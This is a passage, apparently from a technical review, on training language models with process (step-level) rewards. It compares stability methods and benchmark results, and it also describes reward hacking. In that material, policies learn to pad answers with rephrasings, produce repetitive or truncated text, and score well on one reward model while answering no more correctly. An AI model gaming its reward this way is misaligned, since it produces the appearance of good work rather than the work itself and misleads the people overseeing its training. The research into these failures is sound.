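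| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent did worse on Content Selection than before training, although its average over all tasks was still above the untrained model's. Reducing the weight reversed most of the damage. It raised the Fine Cut score by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone. On the other three stages, the agent's results were similar overall to those with the outcome reward alone. It scored 0.052 higher on Narrative Sequencing and slightly lower on Content Selection and Rough Cut.

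Even the fixed weight beat the outcome reward alone on Fine Cut, which suggests that turn-by-turn ratings carry useful information there. The team attributes this to long attempts mixing good and bad turns, while an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the untrained model's attempts, it marked 17% of Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative. On the other stages, it marked 43% to 55% as positive and 9% to 12% as negative. But Gemini also supplied the process reward, so these ratings aren't an independent check on whether the turns were good.

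The Fine Cut gain was also measured on 26 test tasks, with one training run per method, using another language model's ratings of the finished edits. The process judge and the outcome judge are different models, but both are from Google's Gemini family and may share some biases.

After about 20 updates without a process reward, the agent still had some of the habits that reward had encouraged. It made nearly twice as many tool calls as the agent trained on the outcome reward alone, and it ran out of room more often. Some of this extra inspection may have been useful, given the better Fine Cut scores.

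The team chose when to reduce the weight after looking at the reward curves from the fixed-weight run. A new task would require a similar trial run, or someone would have to watch the outcome reward and reduce the weight when that reward stopped improving. The method also needs an outcome reward good enough to guide the rest of training. A team that uses step scores because it has no known answers would not have one.

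## Runs that stayed stable, and what they did differently

Some runs in earlier sections became stable only after repairs, such as Gao and colleagues' Clip and Delta, PURE's use of known answers for a tenth of the problems, and the format rule in *SPARK*. Other teams designed the step reward differently from the start, and several reported gains over hundreds or thousands of updates. Most of these teams also rewarded correct final answers, so it is often hard to tell whether the step reward was sound or the answer checker kept a flawed one from damaging training.

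In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the oldest of these results, DeepSeek normalized each step score against all the others in the group, then credited every step with the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. The policy did better than with an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one learned score per solution, though Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, put the gain over ORMs at only 1–2%. Because the comparison was with an ORM, an answer checker doesn't explain the advantage. But when Gao and colleagues normalized their PRM's scores in a similar way, they only delayed the collapse, so DeepSeek's normalization may have helped without being what kept its run stable.

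### Paying for progress

Setlur and colleagues, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, changed what the step score measures. Instead of the chance of success after a step, they rewarded the change in that chance, as measured by a second model that they call the prover:

progress = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step

Here is an example with invented numbers:

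| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Set up the right equation | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Make an algebra mistake | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Repeat the result | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the reward were the chance of success after each step, this failed solution would earn a total of 1.30, and restating the problem ten more times would add 4.0. If the reward is progress, the total is −0.30 and the restatements add nothing. Progress always adds up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, because the intermediate values cancel, much as they do in Delta.

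The prover has to be a different model from the policy, because rewarding the policy's own progress would only duplicate the training signal from the outcome reward. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step, so its chance of success hardly changes. In experiments, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover for policies with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

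The policies trained on the progress reward plus an outcome reward for a correct final answer, while the comparison runs used only the outcome reward. With both rewards, accuracy on MATH rose by 11 points for the 2B policy and 15 points for the 9B policy. Both gains were more than 7 points larger than with the outcome reward alone, although a separate chart shows a 6-point advantage for the 9B policy. The 2B policy matched the outcome-only run with about a sixth as many updates and less than half the computation, including the computation used to score every step.

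These are also the longest runs in this section, with 10,000 updates for the 2B policy and 5,000 for the 9B policy. The network that estimated progress stayed frozen throughout, even though the policy soon became stronger than the prover. Frequent retraining is therefore not always necessary.

The same paper also reports a collapse. Setlur and colleagues replaced progress with the estimated chance of success itself, which earlier PRMs used, and kept the outcome reward. Test accuracy dropped "quite quickly" while the training reward kept rising. They don't say after how many updates this began.

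A similar collapse occurred when the score was the prover's chance of success. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" because this harmless step earned a positive score. The paper's main text describes policies that "only produce re-phrasings", but the four printed answers go on to attempt the problem, and only one is correct. In one of the wrong answers, the policy has to count the ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people. It writes the correct formula but gives 104,005 instead of 12,650.

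This comparison is good evidence that the form of the step reward matters. Both the stable and the collapsing runs used the answer reward, so it can't have been enough on its own to prevent collapse. But the team did not report a run with progress rewards alone, so the method may still need known answers.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

PRIME, the method described in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, February 2025), retrains the reward model at every update instead of keeping it frozen. DeepSeek had considered such retraining too resource-intensive for PRMs, but it is practical in PRIME because it needs no step labels.

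The reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for each token is

β × log(probability under the reward model ÷ probability under the reference model)

A token gets a positive reward if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The formula resembles the usual drift penalty but doesn't include the policy's probability. With β at 0.05, as in the experiments, a token gets a reward of about 0.035 if the reward model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does.

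To train the reward model, the program adds up the token rewards in a solution, converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct, and compares that probability with the answer checker's verdict. A total of 0 converts to 50%, and 2.2 to about 90%. By learning to predict verdicts for whole solutions, the model also learns to score every token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this technique and found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

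In each update, the policy wrote four solutions to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. The program graded the answers, dropped problems that were too easy or too hard, scored the tokens, and retrained the reward model on the graded solutions. It then computed two advantages, one from the token rewards and one from the verifiable reward, and trained the policy on their sum. The reward model started as a copy of the reference model, so every token reward was zero at first.

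The main policy started from a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table shows its average accuracy (%) over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 updates with each of four training algorithms. REINFORCE here subtracts no baseline.

| Algorithm | Verifiable reward alone | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
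| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for RLOO with the verifiable reward alone, but the seven scores for that run average 38.1, so the gain with RLOO is 2.9 points, not 4.1. The PRIME run continued to 592 updates and reached about 44%, while the comparison run stopped at 240. PRIME also reached the comparison run's training reward in 40% as many updates.

Cui and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model helps. They trained a dedicated reward model on 500,000 additional solutions and used it in two runs, one with the model frozen and one with it retrained at every update. They compared both with the ordinary version, which started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy. They measured how often each model scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

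The frozen model started out accurate but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the two retrained models improved. The policy did better when the dedicated model was retrained than when it stayed frozen, and it did best with the retrained ordinary model. This last result surprised the team, who suggest that a reward model trained only on the policy's own solutions suffers less from a mismatch between its training data and what it scores.

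The experiment clearly shows that a frozen reward model can lose accuracy during training. It is weaker evidence that retraining prevents collapse, because the team reports no collapse even with the frozen model over about 240 updates. The verifiable reward was part of the advantage in all three runs and may have protected the policy.

PRIME uses known answers both to train the reward model and to reward the policy directly. The published runs can't separate the two effects, and none of them used the token rewards alone. If the policy found text that the reward model overrated, the checker would mark the resulting answers wrong, and the next round of retraining would lower their scores. This correction seems a plausible reason for the stability, but it works only while correct answers are available.

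The program subtracts the average reward once for every token, much like the early PURE baseline that led the policy to shrink its answers to one step. Cui and colleagues report no similar problem, perhaps because the token rewards start at zero and the reward model can learn to give low scores to short, wrong answers.

When the PRIME team skipped the initial fine-tuning and trained a 32B model, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after about 50 updates. The team suspects the policy's answers had become too similar. This plateau differs from a divergence, in which the learned reward would have kept rising.

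Another team's paper, *Linking Process to Outcome*, reports a smaller advantage for PRIME, which averages 44.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for the verifiable reward alone. This suggests that the benefit depends on the set-up. It isn't a failed replication, because the training data and the set of benchmarks differ from those Cui and colleagues used.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses a similar log-ratio for agents and learns it by comparing pairs of attempts at the same task. PRIME needs a trustworthy outcome reward for every problem, but that reward can give partial credit. On programming problems, it was the share of tests passed, so the paper is a little too strict in describing PRIME as suitable only for tasks where the outcome is right or wrong.

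### Linking each step to the final answer

The strongest evidence for stable training without known answers comes from conditional reward modeling (CRM), the method proposed in *Linking Process to Outcome*. Its network estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

log(1 − h)

Suppose a solution has four steps with h values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.05. The rewards are about −0.05, −0.11, −0.92 and −0.05, which add up to about −1.12 before rounding. Multiplying the four chances of staying correct (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives 0.325, whose logarithm is also about −1.12. The summed reward is therefore the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right.

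This keeps every reward at or below zero, so adding steps can't raise the total. A hundred filler lines with an h of 0.01 each would lower it by about 1.0, whereas an ordinary PRM that scored each line 0.99 would raise it by 99.

The team trained the network on Math-Shepherd's labels. For a correct solution, training raises the network's estimate of the chance that every step is right. For a wrong one, it lowers that estimate and also teaches the network to identify the first bad step. For comparison, the team also trained two other models on the same data: an ordinary PRM and PQM, a PRM that learns to rank the steps within a solution.

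Each reward model then trained its own Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy, with 64 problems per update and four solutions to each. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks are:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 |
| PQM | 36.6 |
| CRM | 48.5 |
| Verifiable reward | 43.7 |
| CRM + verifiable reward | 49.7 |

CRM alone beat the verifiable reward by almost 5 points. Part of that lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On that benchmark, CRM alone even beat CRM combined with the verifiable reward by 10 points. Without AIME 2024, CRM alone still leads the verifiable reward by about 3 points.

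PQM led to the same failure as the ordinary PRM, with long, repetitive solutions and an early collapse in accuracy on MATH problems. The paper charts the timing but doesn't give an update number. In one of its examples of reward hacking, the problem is to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The policy correctly works out that the middle term is 9, which makes the sum 81, but then writes "9 · 99" and starts again. It repeats "Sum of the first 9 terms", and its lines shrink until they contain only "Let" or "Let9". In a second example, about the possessions of a town's residents, the policy drifts into repeated requests for the values of an unrelated function.

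The accuracy figures probably come from versions saved before the worst of this. The policy trained on the ordinary PRM scored 71.6% on MATH-500, which would be hard to reach with solutions like these.

The team also tested which part of the method mattered. They trained two policies on the logarithms of the ordinary PRM's and PQM's scores, and a third on CRM's estimates without the logarithm. All three runs soon showed reward hacking, this time with solutions that became much shorter, so CRM's network and its formula both seem necessary. The runs' average scores were 35.3% to 36.8%. Two runs scored identically on four of the six benchmarks, which may mean that both evaluated versions were from early in training, before the policies had changed much.

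Known answers in the policy's training can't explain the stability this time, because there were none. Known answers did help produce the Math-Shepherd labels, but reinforcement learning on the 57,000 problems didn't require them.

It is less clear why CRM avoided short, empty replies. Its reward is at most zero, however many good steps a solution contains, so a single harmless sentence could score close to the maximum if the network gave it a low h. The team reports that CRM's policy wrote more phrases such as "let's check" as training went on. They attribute this to the link between each step and the outcome, but the loss function doesn't guarantee a low score for a reply that stops too soon. The result also comes from one policy and one main training run per reward, so a test with other models would be valuable.

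### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate, published in May 2026 by Agrawal and colleagues, limits the PRM's influence instead of changing its scores. The policy generates eight solutions to a problem, and the answer checker marks them. If some are right and some are wrong, the program uses ordinary GRPO. If all are right, it does nothing further. The PRM supplies the training signal only when all eight are wrong.

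For those problems, the program uses VeriGate's summed and normalized step scores. They resemble the step-level reward in *DeepSeekMath*, but they can't override the answer checker when it can tell solutions apart.

The PRM's step scores could still shape training on about two in five MATH problems. The 1.5B policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO.

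The runs lasted 900 updates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 800 for the 7B version. The smaller policy averaged 27.8% over six benchmarks with VeriGate, compared with 24.8% with ordinary GRPO, and the larger one averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0%. The paper's reported gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. Most of the smaller policy's gain comes from the AMC competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, VeriGate reached 41.6%, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO and 44.4% for Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no step scores.

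VeriGate's stability came mainly from its gate. With the PRM as the only reward, multiplying the step scores left the 1.5B policy at 14.2% on MATH-500. Putting the gate in front of the multiplied scores raised accuracy to 39.6%, so the answer checker prevented nearly all of the damage this reward did on its own. Summing the scores instead of multiplying them helped a little more. VeriGate, which sums them, did better than the gated product on four of the six benchmarks and equally well on the other two.

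At 7B, training on the multiplied scores did almost no harm even without the gate. The model reached 61.0% on MATH-500, compared with 61.7% for GRPO. A larger policy may be less vulnerable, but the 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so restricts how far a policy can change. The 1.5B runs did not use LoRA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

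Agrawal and colleagues argue that VeriGate's score normalization also makes it harder to exploit. If a new habit raises every score for a problem by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the gain. But if only one of the eight solutions has the habit, that solution still gets a higher advantage, and the habit can spread.

The test for reward hacking used 2,969 MATH problems that the 1.5B policy had failed at every attempt, even after a first round of GRPO. With the multiplied scores, the PRM's reward rose rapidly while the verifiable reward stayed close to zero. The verifiable reward also barely moved with VeriGate or ordinary GRPO, so these curves show the two rewards diverging but can't show a collapse.

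A second PRM gave a clearer warning. The team trained against Qwen's 7B PRM and then had the Math-Shepherd PRM score the same solutions:

| Training reward | Qwen PRM | Math-Shepherd PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy had learned to score well on one particular PRM, and the other PRM didn't rate it as highly. These two PRMs came from different teams and were trained on different labels, whereas Choudhury's reward models were similar and all made the same mistakes. The team takes VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning, but the two policies were about equally likely to answer correctly.

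After training only on the hard problems, the policy rewarded with multiplied scores unexpectedly reached 36.4% on MATH-500, compared with 35.0% for VeriGate and 20.0% for ordinary GRPO. The same kind of reward had led to 14.2% after training on the full set of MATH problems. Agrawal and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the result shows that a policy can appear to hack its reward on the training problems and still do comparatively well on a test.

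Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that Qwen's PRM recognized 95% of correct steps on PRMBench but only 31% of wrong ones. They attribute this bias toward accepting steps partly to the training data, since 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct even though only 14% of the complete solutions are.

A PRM does more harm in training by accepting wrong steps than by rejecting good ones. With a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each step by e^(score/β), then rescales. If β is 0.1 and a PRM scores a wrong step 0.9 instead of 0.4, that step becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it would have been at 0.4. A good step that is scored too low becomes rarer, but the policy can often reach the answer another way.

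PRISM trains the PRM to score a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same beginning. Some of the wrong examples are later steps from the same solution, moved earlier to a point where they don't yet follow. This could teach a PRM to give low scores to conclusions that appear before the steps that support them. PRISM reduced the share of the benchmark's wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69% to 47%, and the paper also reports better results when training policies. Because the PRM still accepts nearly half of those wrong steps, a policy trained against it could still be rewarded for errors.
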